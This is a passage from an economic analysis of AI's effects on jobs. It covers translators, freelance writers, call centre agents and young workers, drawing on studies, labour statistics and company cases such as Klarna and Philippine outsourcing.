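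Areas with many immigrants may have both more searches for Google Translate and more work for translators, which would hide part of any displacement. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore used an instrumental variable to try to isolate differences in use unrelated to local demand for translators. They also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none. Both supported the result. But translators can work for clients anywhere, so one in Ohio may lose work when a client in Oregon starts using the app. A comparison of local areas misses such losses, so the figure of 28,000 could be too low.

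Frey notes that the US translation industry's revenue grew from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021. Consumer prices rose by about 18 per cent over those years, so revenue fell by about 6 per cent after inflation. If translation had become cheaper and demand for paid translation had been elastic, real revenue should have risen.

More recent US figures are mixed. The first and third rows below use earlier Bureau of Labor Statistics figures quoted by Slator, a language-industry news site, and the second comes from the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*.

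| US translators and interpreters | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Number of jobs | 2023–2025 | −6% |
| Share of all US employment | From peak to latest figure | Almost −20% |
| Median pay | 2023–2024 | +5%, to $59,940 |
| Median pay | 2024–2025 | +0.4%, to $60,170 |

The Bureau expects 2 per cent more jobs by 2035. Its figures combine translators, who work with text, and interpreters, who work with speech, often in schools and hospitals. Machines took over text first, so written translation has probably done worse than the totals suggest. The pay figures also leave out the self-employed, who held about a third of the jobs in 2023.

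The Financial Times finds that typical pay for translators is now below the average for the whole economy, but the Bureau's median for translators remains above the median for all workers. Both can be true because a few very high earners raise the economy-wide average but not the median.

### A trillion words a month

People now translate about a trillion words a month with Google's services (Yao, 2026, *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate*). Human translators would need about 20 million people working full time to match that volume at 2,500 words a day each, and the work would cost $100 billion a month at 10 cents a word. Clients would never have ordered most of this translation at human prices, so the growth in volume is far larger than the loss of paid work.

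Little of the growth in machine translation produces revenue, even for the companies that provide it. Colliander (2026), in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, cites a BBC estimate that direct sales of machine translation came to $1.4 billion in 2025, not counting general AI subscriptions.

The same contrast appears within the European Commission. Its machine translation service delivered 19 million pages in 2017 and 890 million in 2025, when its translation department produced about 2.5 million. The department still had 1,944 staff in 2024, according to the Commission's *Translating for Europe* (2025). More than half of the department's work was for lawmaking, where the EU needs reliable versions in 24 languages no matter how cheap machine translation is.

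For translation, the answer to the first two of the four questions is therefore clearly yes. The price fell to almost nothing and the quantity rose enormously. But the extra output needed hardly any human work, so translators were in the same position as Jevons's sailmakers. Frey expects cheap translation to help small firms in cities such as Nairobi and Dhaka sell services abroad. That could create jobs there, but few of them would be for translators.

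### Correcting the machine's draft

Until recently, translators were an example of how AI could make work cheaper without eliminating many jobs. Slow Boring's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* argued in 2023 that AI had not put many of them out of work. One reason was the growth of *post-editing*, in which a translator corrects a machine's first draft. This cost clients about 40 per cent less than ordinary translation, so they had more documents translated. Translators earned less per word but got through more words per hour.

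Whether translators benefit depends on how much faster they can work. Suppose 100 translators each produce 40,000 words a month at 10 cents a word. Agencies switch to post-editing, pay 5 cents a word and charge clients 40 per cent less. If the price elasticity of demand (ε) is 1, clients order 67 per cent more words.

| | Words per translator | Monthly income | Translators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
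| Translating from scratch | 40,000 | $4,000 | 100 |
| Post-editing, twice as fast | 80,000 | $4,000 | 83 |
| Post-editing, 30% faster | 52,000 | $2,600 | 128 |

If post-editing doubles translators' speed, 17 of them lose their work and the rest earn as much as before. If it makes them only 30 per cent faster, there is work for 28 more, but everyone earns 35 per cent less. A lower rate per word therefore doesn't show that clients need fewer translators.

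Translators' accounts suggest the work has not sped up enough to make up for the lower rates. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, told the Financial Times that one agency cut its rate from $5 per minute of video to $1.50 when it introduced post-editing. He would have to work more than three times as fast to earn the same per hour. Another translator reported cuts of about 50 per cent in per-word rates. Mark Rawson, who translates between Chinese and English, finds careful checking "two or three times harder than pure translation work", because he has to compare both texts closely.

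Many experienced translators refuse post-editing, and less skilled people take it on. This is roughly what Autor and Thompson would predict when a machine takes over the expert part of a job. They would also predict higher employment, but translators' share of US jobs has fallen, most likely because many clients don't use a human translator at all. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) attributes translators' poor pay more to agencies that impose post-editing on them than to the technology, and finds that other language-technology jobs are doing well.

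In a survey by the Swedish union DIK, reported by Colliander, 36 per cent of translators said AI had made it harder to get assignments and 46 per cent said it was pushing down pay. *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026) cites an industry report on China in which clients receive nearly 30 per cent of translations as unedited machine output and about 40 per cent as machine output edited by people. The industry's output fell in 2025 while its workforce grew by 0.9 per cent, to 6.9 million. More people therefore shared less revenue, although the output figure excludes technology companies that sell AI translation.

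Four Chinese translators interviewed in 虎嗅网's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026) describe a split market. High-end written translation paid 350–500 yuan per 1,000 characters in 2017, while typical rates are now 150–200 yuan or less. Over the same period, one translation company's daily interpreting rate rose from 3,500 yuan to as much as 8,000 for specialised medical work. Beginners can no longer get the low-paid assignments that used to give them experience. AI isn't the only cause. The pandemic stopped most conferences, and foreign companies have cut back in China. Outsourcing is also a major reason for low pay among British public service interpreters, according to Lingua Media Connect's *What does Translation and Interpreting Studies know about the economic lived realities* (2026).

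How long post-editing lasts depends on how well machines translate without it. The Open Knowledge Association, a Swiss non-profit that translates Wikipedia articles with AI, studied 119 articles and found that its editors had changed 27 per cent of the machine's text. Between 5 and 6 per cent of the errors altered the meaning. Colliander also describes a medical text in which AI turned "micro" into "milli", a thousandfold increase in the dose. Clients will probably keep paying for checks on such texts. The association's founder, John Zimmerman, thinks machine translation alone is often the right choice for internal documents and product lists, and the Financial Times reports that more companies are dropping post-editing.

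### Why freelance platforms react first

Many translators and writers find clients on websites such as Upwork and Fiverr, where clients advertise jobs and freelancers bid for them. Effects of AI show up there early. A typical contract covers a single piece of work, such as an article, so a client who prefers ChatGPT can stop ordering without dismissing anyone. The client can also compare the freelancer's price with the cost of an AI subscription, because both pay for finished text. An employee whose writing tasks disappear may get other work from the same employer, whereas a freelancer has to find another client. The platforms record adverts, prices and contracts as they happen, so researchers don't have to wait for a national survey.

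Google Translate affected these markets as well. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study by Yilmaz and colleagues, who compared language pairs that received better machine translation at different times. The number of routine translation contracts fell by 13 to 20 per cent. Translators' earnings also fell, and since their prices hardly changed, the drop came from clients buying less human work.

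### Adverts, contracts and earnings after ChatGPT

The first studies of ChatGPT's effect on freelancers found losses within months of its release in November 2022. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) used work histories from Upwork to compare freelancers in occupations exposed to AI with other freelancers. The exposed group won about 2 per cent fewer contracts a month and earned about 5 per cent less. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) notes that experience did not protect them, and top-rated freelancers may have lost the most.

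*AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?* (2023) found larger losses among translators. Compared with similar freelancers in construction design, they accepted 9.0 per cent fewer jobs and earned 29.7 per cent less. This implies that they earned about 23 per cent less per job, either because rates fell or because the jobs became smaller. Unlike the freelancers in the Google Translate study, these translators seem to have lost income on the work they kept.

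Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) counted job adverts instead of contracts. Adverts for writing and coding fell by 21 per cent relative to those for jobs that rely more on manual skills, and adverts for image creation fell by 17 per cent after image generators appeared, according to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025). Teutloff and colleagues (2025) studied over three million adverts and found that demand fell by 20 to 50 per cent for skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, with the sharpest falls in short jobs. Experienced freelancers in complementary fields such as machine learning gained work, but novices in the same fields lost it.

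All of these studies compare one group of freelancers with another. If displaced writers start bidding for other jobs, the comparison group also does worse and the measured gap shrinks. If clients move their budgets from articles to videos, the gap grows even though total demand for freelancers hasn't changed. The first two years of data also provide little evidence about the effects of current models, which write far better than the original ChatGPT.

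The decline has continued. New translation projects on large online marketplaces fell by almost 50 per cent in the two years after ChatGPT's release, according to Oxford Internet Institute figures cited by the Financial Times. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) find in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* that adverts for content writing on Upwork fell more than twice as fast as all adverts between early 2023 and early 2025. Content writing then dropped from about 1.8 to 1.3 per cent of adverts in the year to early 2026. People still want text, since content writing accounts for 14.5 per cent of the ChatGPT conversations they sampled.

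### Money that moved from freelancers to AI

Payment records, unlike adverts, can show what clients bought instead of hiring freelancers. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) follows firms that were hiring through online marketplaces before ChatGPT's release, using payment records from Ramp, the expense management company where he works. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the marketplaces' share of these firms' total spending fell from 0.66 to 0.14 per cent, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 per cent. More than half of the firms that had used the marketplaces in spring 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

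Stevens then compares firms that relied heavily on freelancers before ChatGPT with firms that used them little. The heaviest users cut freelance spending most and raised AI spending most. For every dollar they cut from freelance spending, they spent an extra $0.03 on AI. In the next group, the figure was $0.30. Stevens thinks the true figure is between the two.

The $0.03 is a weak estimate of what AI costs to do a freelancer's work. Stevens reports the two changes behind it as 15 and 0.8 percentage points of spending, which would give about $0.05. He also grouped firms by their spending in a single quarter, so the top group probably includes firms in the middle of an unusually large freelance project, whose spending would have fallen anyway. The group's spending had been even higher at the end of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Young firms may also have replaced freelancers with employees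 as they grew, and the data leave out the wages of staff who now write the prompts.

Across all the firms, AI's share of spending rose by more than five times as much as the freelance marketplaces' share fell, so most of the money spent on AI didn't come from freelancers. But the study shows that many firms stopped buying freelance work while their AI spending grew, and that they could have replaced that work with AI very cheaply. If these firms now commission ten times as many product descriptions, the writers who used to produce them get none of the extra work.

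### Categories that grew and freelancers who moved

Some kinds of freelance work have grown as a share of Upwork's adverts. In the year to early 2026, mobile app development's share rose 2.3 percentage points, the most of any category, and video and animation's rose 1.4 points. Software testing, contract law and digital marketing also increased their shares. Web development's share fell 2.0 points, so part of the growth in mobile apps may come from clients who want an app instead of a website.

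Chin and colleagues checked whether clients cut back most on the kinds of work people do with ChatGPT. Of 63 categories, 43 fit this pattern, either losing share of Upwork adverts if they were relatively common in ChatGPT use or gaining share if they were uncommon. The other 20 did the opposite. Because the total number of adverts fell between early 2023 and early 2025, a category could gain share and still have fewer adverts than before.

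Fixed-price adverts that ask for AI skills or tools have budgets about 52 per cent higher than others in the same category and month. On hourly contracts, the advertised rate is only 1.5 per cent higher, but freelancers work 41 per cent more hours in the first 90 days. Chin and colleagues, who work for OpenAI and Upwork, compare this to the rebound effect, since clients may attempt bigger projects when some steps become cheaper. That is possible, but it may instead be that clients with large projects are more likely to ask for AI. The demand argument needs evidence that the same clients bought more hours after AI lowered their costs.

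Some freelancers have tried to follow demand into other fields. Chin and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yiu and others in which some freelancers exposed to AI moved away from their old fields and bid for more valuable contracts, while others bid less or left the platform. Skills specific to one field made moving harder. A translator who has spent ten years on legal Estonian, for example, would be close to starting again in video editing.

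Freelancers who use AI can still lose work to it. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, of whom 21 used AI and 16, including 13 of the AI users, said it was replacing human work. One designer said that a logo used to take three to five days and that AI now makes one in at most 15 minutes. If a workday is eight hours, clients would need to order about a hundred times as many logos to fill the designer's same hours.

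### What freelance markets can say about salaried work

Freelance data probably overstate how many employees AI will displace in the short run. Suppose a marketing assistant spends one day a week writing product descriptions. If AI does that work, her employer can give her something else to do that day, but a freelancer who sells only product descriptions loses all of his income. The assistant may even use ChatGPT to write the descriptions that her company used to buy from him. Data from the freelance platform would then show a loss of work, even though no salaried job had disappeared.

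New online translation projects fell by almost half in two years, while translators' share of US employment fell more slowly, by nearly a fifth in about five years. The comparison is rough because the first measure covers new orders worldwide and the second covers existing jobs in one country. Employers also reduce staff partly by not replacing people who leave, so the freelance figures may be a better guide to hiring for narrow, text-based jobs than to layoffs. They are a poor guide to jobs whose tasks an employer can't easily separate and buy one at a time.

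## Call centre workers

Many companies pay outside firms, often abroad, by the hour or by the call to handle customer service, so they can hand part of the work to AI almost as easily as the clients of freelance translators can.

### Why people call

Value The Markets' *AI shakes up the call center industry* explains that the industry calls much of this work "break/fix", because something is broken, wrong or confusing and the customer expects the agent to fix it. The number of such calls depends mainly on how many parcels go missing and how many bills contain mistakes. Callers usually pay nothing, so they see no lower price when calls become cheaper to answer. The company's cost per call does fall, but it generally wants fewer calls.

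Better service can even reduce the number of calls, because a customer who gets the right refund the first time doesn't need to call again. When the Swedish payments company Klarna introduced an AI assistant in February 2024, repeat inquiries fell by 25 per cent, apparently because the assistant made fewer errors than people did, according to Fortune (2024).

AI could still increase demand for customer support by shortening waits that deter people from calling. Someone who expects to spend 40 minutes on hold may put up with a small wrong charge, but might well query it if an answer took two minutes. Companies could also stop hiding their phone numbers and offer new kinds of help, such as advice on which product to buy. The idea is plausible, since medical imaging grew quickly after digital images shortened the wait for results. But companies rarely know how many customers gave up without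 calling, and there is little direct evidence that AI has led these people to seek help.

The number of break/fix calls that customers could make but don't is also limited. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 contacts a month, and another 100,000 customers have a problem but don't bother to ask for help. If AI makes asking effortless, contacts double to 200,000. If AI also resolves two thirds of those without a human agent, about 67,000 are left for staff, a third fewer than before.

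### Agents with an AI assistant

The best-known early study is *Generative AI at Work*, in which the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 support agents at a software company. An AI assistant suggested replies during each chat, which the agent could use or ignore. The 2023 version, which Fortune (2026) cites, found that the assistant raised issues resolved per hour by 14 per cent. The version published in 2025 put the increase at 15 per cent, the figure given in the Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Novices gained the most, resolving about a third more issues per hour in the 2023 version, while the most experienced agents hardly became faster.

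This result measures output per worker, not how many workers a company needs, though economists and companies sometimes cite it as good news for workers. If the number of contacts stays the same, 87 agents can now do the work of 100, so the company needs 15 per cent more contacts to keep all 100 busy. If wages are 70 per cent of the cost of a contact, that cost falls by about 9 per cent and the break-even elasticity is about 1.5, but the customers who decide whether to call don't see that cost.

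A company can make such a cut without dismissing anyone. Roughly half of customer service agents leave within a year, according to McKinsey figures that Value The Markets cites, so a centre with 100 agents that stopped hiring would have 87 after about three months. As with telephone operators, most of the loss would fall on people who would otherwise have been hired.

### Contacts that never reach a person

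Since that study, companies have given AI many contacts to handle from start to finish. This affects employment far more than an assistant does:

| Use of AI | Agents needed for the same contacts | Growth in contacts needed to keep 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Helps agents resolve 15% more per hour | 87 | 15% |
| Resolves two thirds alone | 33 | 200% |
| Resolves 80% alone | 20 | 400% |

The last two rows assume that the remaining contacts take as long as the average contact did before AI. In practice, AI handles the easier ones. If the remaining third take twice as long as the average, the company still needs 67 agents, and contacts have to grow by only 50 per cent for everyone to keep their job.

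Klarna is the best-documented case. In its first month, Klarna's AI assistant held 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of the company's customer service chats (Contrary Research). Klarna said that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and that conversations took two minutes instead of 11. These claims are hard to reconcile, because 700 agents each working 160 hours a month would have less than three minutes per chat. Either agents normally handled about four chats at once, or the AI took mostly short, simple ones, which would make the comparison with 11 minutes unfair to the human agents.

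Klarna stopped hiring and laid off staff. It later partly reversed this, hiring people again after customers complained, according to IBTimes UK's *Klarna Slashed 40% of its Staff for AI*. But its AI assistant kept taking on more work. Customer Experience Dive reports that, according to Klarna's chief executive, the assistant did the work of 853 agents by late 2025 and had saved the company $60 million. WhiteSight's *Klarna Strategy Playbook 2026* (2026) puts the assistant's share of chats at 80 per cent. The rehiring therefore looks like a correction to how Klarna handles difficult cases, with people still answering a smaller share of chats than in 2024.

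These figures also allow a rough check on whether easier service brought in many more contacts. If 700 agents' work was two thirds of the total, all of Klarna's chats would have needed 1,050 agents in early 2024. If 853 agents' work was 80 per cent, they would have needed about 1,070 almost two years later. The total hardly grew, even though Klarna was growing fast. The check relies on the company's own conversions and on figures from slightly different dates, so contacts could have risen moderately, but not threefold or fivefold.

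Klarna says its total headcount fell by 49 per cent between late 2022 and late 2025 while its revenue rose by 104 per cent. The headcount figure is a poor measure of what happened to customer service jobs because it includes engineers and marketing staff. Outsource Accelerator's *Klarna's Quiet Second Leg* also reports that Klarna outsourced 750 customer service roles to Foundever and Accenture six months before it announced its AI assistant's results. Those jobs left Klarna's payroll but still existed, and Klarna's headcount wouldn't show whether AI later replaced some of them.

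Microsoft has made larger cuts, shrinking its customer service workforce from around 50,000 to 40,000 over several years, according to Outlook Business, which summarises a Bloomberg report. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Touts $500 Million AI Savings While Slashing Jobs* (2025) reports that a senior executive told staff AI had saved more than $500 million in the company's call centres in one year. That is $50,000 for each lost job, close to a year's wages for an American agent. The two figures cover different periods, but they are what one would expect if most of the saving came from a smaller payroll.

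Uber recently cut about 10 per cent of its customer service staff, and Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut hundreds of roles. It is hard to say how much of this is due to AI without knowing how many customer enquiries there were, since a company may also have had fewer customer problems to fix or sent the calls abroad.

Some workers at outsourcing firms have already noticed that fewer customers reach them. An agent in the Philippines told reporters that when his company's AI assistant settles an issue, the issue never reaches a person, "leaving us with no tasks to work on" (Hiru News).

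### A worldwide fall in employment

In October 2026, *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, reported that worldwide call centre employment was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Revelio's quarterly figures go back to 2009. The latest eight of those 70 quarters are the only ones in which employment was lower than a year earlier, and the most recent fall was the steepest.

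The decline began in high-income countries. In middle-income countries, call centre employment had risen and fallen with other office and administrative work until ChatGPT appeared. Since then it has stalled or fallen while other white-collar employment has kept growing, so a general economic slowdown is an unlikely cause. This comparison can't separate the effect of AI chatbots from that of older self-service tools, such as apps that let customers change a booking themselves, but those tools were spreading for years while call centres were still hiring.

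Revelio also followed people in middle-income countries who left call centres for other jobs. Only 10.8 per cent of them moved into technical support, customer success (helping business clients use a product), or software and data, where median pay was 7 to 13 per cent higher. Half went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. Total white-collar employment is growing in these countries, but mostly in jobs that former call centre workers don't get.

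The number of customer service representatives in the US fell 3.7 per cent, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, according to Contact Center Pipeline (2026). Simple AI's *The Contact Center Workforce Just Hit Its 2034 Forecast, Nine Years Early* cites a much larger loss of 218,000 in 2025 alone, from the market research firm CMP Research. Simple AI sells automation to call centres, and CMP seems to count a different group of workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects a further fall of only 5 per cent between 2025 and 2035, which looks low given that the occupation shrank by 3.7 per cent in about two years.

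The effect on pay is less clear. Median pay was $21.53 an hour in May 2025, and Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* finds that salary growth has stalled since then. But according to data from the pay consultancy Payscale, reported by CX Network, employers have started to pay new recruits more than existing agents because they want experienced people for the cases that AI can't settle.

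By Autor and Thompson's reasoning, an assistant that helps novices most should lower agents' pay, while a chatbot that handles the simple contacts should raise it. If chatbots keep taking a larger share of contacts, their effect on pay is likely to become more important, although falling demand for agents can still hold pay down.

### Growth in the Philippines

Philippine call centres have kept hiring. Ayeng (2026), in *AI remains helpful to contact centers*, reports figures from the industry's association:

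| Philippine contact centres and business process firms | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time employees | 1.62 million | 1.68 million | 1.73 million |
| Revenue | $31.7 billion | $33.9 billion | $35.7 billion |

The association's president said the 60,000 added workers counter the idea that AI displaces people. Torsten Slok, who named the "Jevons employment effect", has also argued that AI hasn't displaced offshore workers (Fortune).

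The Philippine figures include finance, accounting and human resources work outsourced by companies abroad, as well as telephone and chat support, so call centre employment in Revelio's narrower sense may have grown less or not at all. AI had also changed little at many of these firms. Two thirds of Philippine companies that export digital services told the World Bank they were introducing AI, but only a quarter had seen any change in the kinds of jobs they offer, according to Manila Bulletin (2025).

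Even if call centres accounted for all 60,000, the jobs may have come from other countries. About 75 per cent of the Philippine industry's clients are in the US. If the new workers are split the same way, around 45,000 of them serve American companies. The US lost about 106,000 customer service representatives between 2023 and early 2026, or roughly 50,000 a year. Relocation could therefore explain most of the American decline on the official count, but only about a fifth on CMP's count. The comparison is crude, because many of the American representatives work in shops or banks and many of the Filipinos do back-office work.

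Philippine firms ranked additional work from existing clients as the main driver of growth in 2025, followed by new clients. Both answers are consistent with jobs moving to the Philippines, but also with clients wanting more service overall. Worldwide employment helps distinguish these explanations, because moving a job from Ohio to Manila leaves the total unchanged. If worldwide employment is falling, the Philippines must have gained fewer jobs than other countries lost.

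AI may be encouraging companies to move call centre work abroad. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that AI makes it easier to trade labour across borders by lowering language barriers, just as automatic translation of eBay listings raised international sales by 17.5 per cent. AI assistants that bring novices' performance closer to that of experienced agents should also encourage relocation, because they make it less risky to open a new centre abroad. Philippine firms can then grow by taking business from competitors, as French manufacturers with robots did, even if the number of calls worldwide does not rise.

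The Philippine outsourcing industry has lowered its growth forecasts. In 2022 the association for the whole sector planned for 2.5 million workers and $59 billion of revenue by 2028. Quiambao (2026), in *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift*, reports that the new range is 1.85 to 2.14 million workers and $43.3 to $50.5 billion. The sector had 1.9 million workers and $40 billion of revenue in 2025, so at the lower end of the range, revenue would grow by 8 per cent over three years while employment would fall by about 3 per cent.

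The association has lowered its employment target because it expects to sell less than it once hoped. Its expectations of revenue per worker have hardly changed. The 2022 plan implied $23,600 per worker in 2028, and the new range implies between $23,400 and $23,600. These figures don't quite support the association's description of the change as a shift from hiring more people to earning more from each one.

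AI could explain the weaker sales if clients now let chatbots handle work they would have sent to Manila, or if competition forces outsourcing firms to pass on their savings. The chief executive of TaskUs, an outsourcing firm, has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 per cent. A price cut of that size would probably lower the industry's revenue from break/fix calls, because clients would not have many more calls to send. But the 2022 plan may have been too ambitious. The Straits Times also points to a bill in the US Congress and proposals from the telecoms regulator that would discourage American companies from sending calls abroad. Clients may delay expanding in the Philippines even before any new rule takes effect.

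## Firms and national labour markets since 2022

Studies of individual occupations can mislead because researchers tend to pick occupations that AI has clearly affected. Firm records and national statistics cover every kind of job, and some studies using these data can separate the work that AI takes over from the growth of the firms that use it. However, these sources rarely record what customers paid or how much they bought.

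### Firms that built their own AI

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, come closest to measuring displacement and growth separately. They searched résumés from 2010 to 2023 for employees who develop AI, used a language model to extract what each firm's AI does, and compared this with the official task list for each occupation. For every occupation at every firm, they measured the average exposure of its tasks to the firm's AI and how concentrated that exposure is in a few tasks. A basic customer service chatbot affects most of an agent's tasks, so average exposure is high. Software that files expense reports affects only one task, so exposure is concentrated and people have more time for their other tasks.

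Firms that adopt AI may differ from other firms in ways that also affect hiring. Hampole and colleagues therefore use an instrument, a source of variation in adoption that should have no other link to the outcome. Firms tend to recruit from the same universities year after year, so a bank that has always hired from a university that later trains many AI specialists can adopt AI more easily than a rival that has not. The estimate uses only the adoption predicted by these old hiring ties. To study occupations within a firm, they combine this prediction with each occupation's average exposure at all other firms.

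Over five years, an occupation whose average exposure was one standard deviation higher lost about 14.5 per cent of its share of the firm's employment. Concentration one standard deviation higher raised the share by about 7.5 per cent. An occupation one standard deviation higher on both measures would keep about 92 per cent of its share (0.855 × 1.075), so the firm would have to grow by about 9 per cent to keep the same number of people in it.

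Firms that adopted AI grew in revenue, profits and employment. Within a firm, highly paid occupations that were highly exposed to AI lost about 3.1 per cent of employment relative to the least exposed. But these occupations are more common at firms that adopt AI, and when Hampole and colleagues include the growth of those firms, the occupations' share of total employment rises slightly. Business, financial and engineering occupations still lost nearly 2 per cent of their share over five years. Food preparation and serving jobs also lost share, although AI did almost none of the work in them. Their employers rarely adopt AI and grew more slowly, which reduced these jobs' share of the total.

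This looks like a scale effect, but some of the growth may be business stealing from competitors, as with French manufacturers that bought robots. Higher revenue doesn't show whether prices fell. A university that trains many AI specialists may also produce better engineers in general, which would help the firms that recruit there even without AI. This affects the estimate of firm growth more than the comparison of occupations within a firm, where anything that helps the whole firm cancels out. The data also mostly predate generative AI and miss AI that firms buy from outside.

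### Junior and senior staff

Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) study generative AI in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, using 1.25 billion job adverts and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. They infer that a company has adopted AI when its adverts describe work with generative AI. They follow the company's foreign affiliates and compare them with similar affiliates of other companies, again using an instrument for adoption. Studying foreign affiliates should help because a parent company is unlikely to adopt AI in response to the job market in one affiliate's country.

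The junior share of the workforce fell at affiliates of companies that adopted AI, mainly because the affiliates employed a larger number of senior people. If an office with 20 juniors and 80 seniors hires ten more seniors, its junior share falls from 20 to about 18 per cent, although no junior has lost a job. Chandar and Klein Teeselink also find signs of modest growth in total employment and productivity. Senior employment moved towards occupations exposed to AI, and junior employment may have moved away from them.

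Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, summarises a study of American firms by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger. At firms that advertised for people to integrate generative AI, junior employment fell by about 9 per cent relative to other firms within six quarters of early 2023. These firms hired fewer juniors, and their senior employment showed no break in trend. The junior share of employment fell in both studies, but only the American one suggests that juniors ended up with fewer jobs, a difference that the share alone does not show.

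Firms are also changing what jobs involve. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used a language model to rate about 9.4 million US job adverts from January 2021 to June 2025 by how much of the work AI could speed up. Average exposure, measured this way, was lower from the third quarter of 2023 than before. Firms advertising fewer of the exposed jobs explained 52 per cent of the decline, and changes to the tasks within similar jobs explained 39.5 per cent. Among senior jobs, the drop in adverts for exposed jobs explained about 71 per cent. A count of jobs by occupation would miss the changes to tasks. However, average exposure had started falling after early 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so AI can't explain the start of the decline.

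### The gap among young workers

The most widely discussed evidence of displacement comes from the records of the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month at firms that remained ADP clients from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, their employment would be 110 per cent of its starting level instead of 89. The shortfall is

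(110 − 89) / 110 ≈ 19%

About half of the 19 per cent gap comes from growth elsewhere, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of these jobs disappeared. Total employment in the age group fell by only 1.9 per cent. The gap is still widening, up from 15 per cent in July 2025.

Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Employment across all ages rose by 6 per cent in the whole sample and by 4 per cent in the most exposed group. Employment of young workers lagged because firms hired fewer of them. Separations, which include dismissals and resignations, became rarer in both exposed and less exposed jobs.

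A gap that affects only young workers suggests that employers changed the mix of people they use in these occupations. If customers had stopped wanting more of what these occupations produce, firms would have needed fewer experienced people too. The gap is weak evidence of how demand for that output responds to price.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also use records of Claude conversations, separating those in which people hand over a task from those in which they get help doing it. In occupations with one standard deviation more handing over, employment growth was 9.8 per cent lower among 22- to 25-year-olds and 3.6 per cent lower among those aged 26 to 30, and the effect faded at older ages. Occupations where people used Claude more for help had slightly higher employment among workers over 40. Remote work and interest rates seem unlikely to produce this pattern.

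### Other explanations for the gap

Jobs exposed to AI differ from other jobs in many other ways. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for some of these differences. The table shows their adjusted gap, in percentage points, between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for 22- to 25-year-olds. They estimate it separately for firms in the data since 2018 and firms in the data since 2021.

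| Adjusted for | Firms since 2018 | Firms since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

The last two rows are statistically weak. Only the −9.1 reaches even the 10 per cent significance level.

Education is therefore the most serious alternative explanation. People who graduated after the pandemic may have learned less, which would hurt hiring in graduate jobs regardless of AI. But AI is also good at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's own effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without this adjustment as the ends of a range. The gap also appears in occupations with few graduates, where it extends to workers up to age 30, so poorer university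 education can't be the whole explanation.

Remote work is more disputed. Managers may be reluctant to hire beginners whom they can't train in person, and jobs that people can do from home are often jobs that AI can help with. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) examine 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts in the US, UK, Canada and Australia. When they consider exposure to AI and exposure to remote work separately, a two-standard-deviation increase in either predicts a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. Gan reports that when they include both, the AI effect shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero, while the remote-work effect remains.

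Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could and still found an AI effect in the payroll data. The results probably differ because of the data. Lambert and Schindler use online professional profiles and classify workers as junior by role, while the payroll study classifies them by age. Neither study can separate two causes that affect nearly the same jobs at nearly the same time.

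Relative to the least exposed jobs, employment of young people in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 percentage points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell back to its old level by November 2022. It fell about another 17 points over the following more than three years. The end of a pandemic boom can explain the return to the old level but not the later decline.

ADP's payroll sample may exaggerate the national gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP data but only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where it was smaller than the margin of error. The two sources show similar gaps for professional, information and financial services (23.1 and 21.3 points). They differ most for education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed its population estimates.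 The ADP clients in the sample are also larger than average, so some young people may have found work at small firms outside the sample.

The Census Bureau paper *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) uses government payroll records and finds that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI fell by 12 per cent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. But hiring fell immediately, when few firms can have reorganised their work around a chatbot. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the decline to monetary policy, according to *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026).

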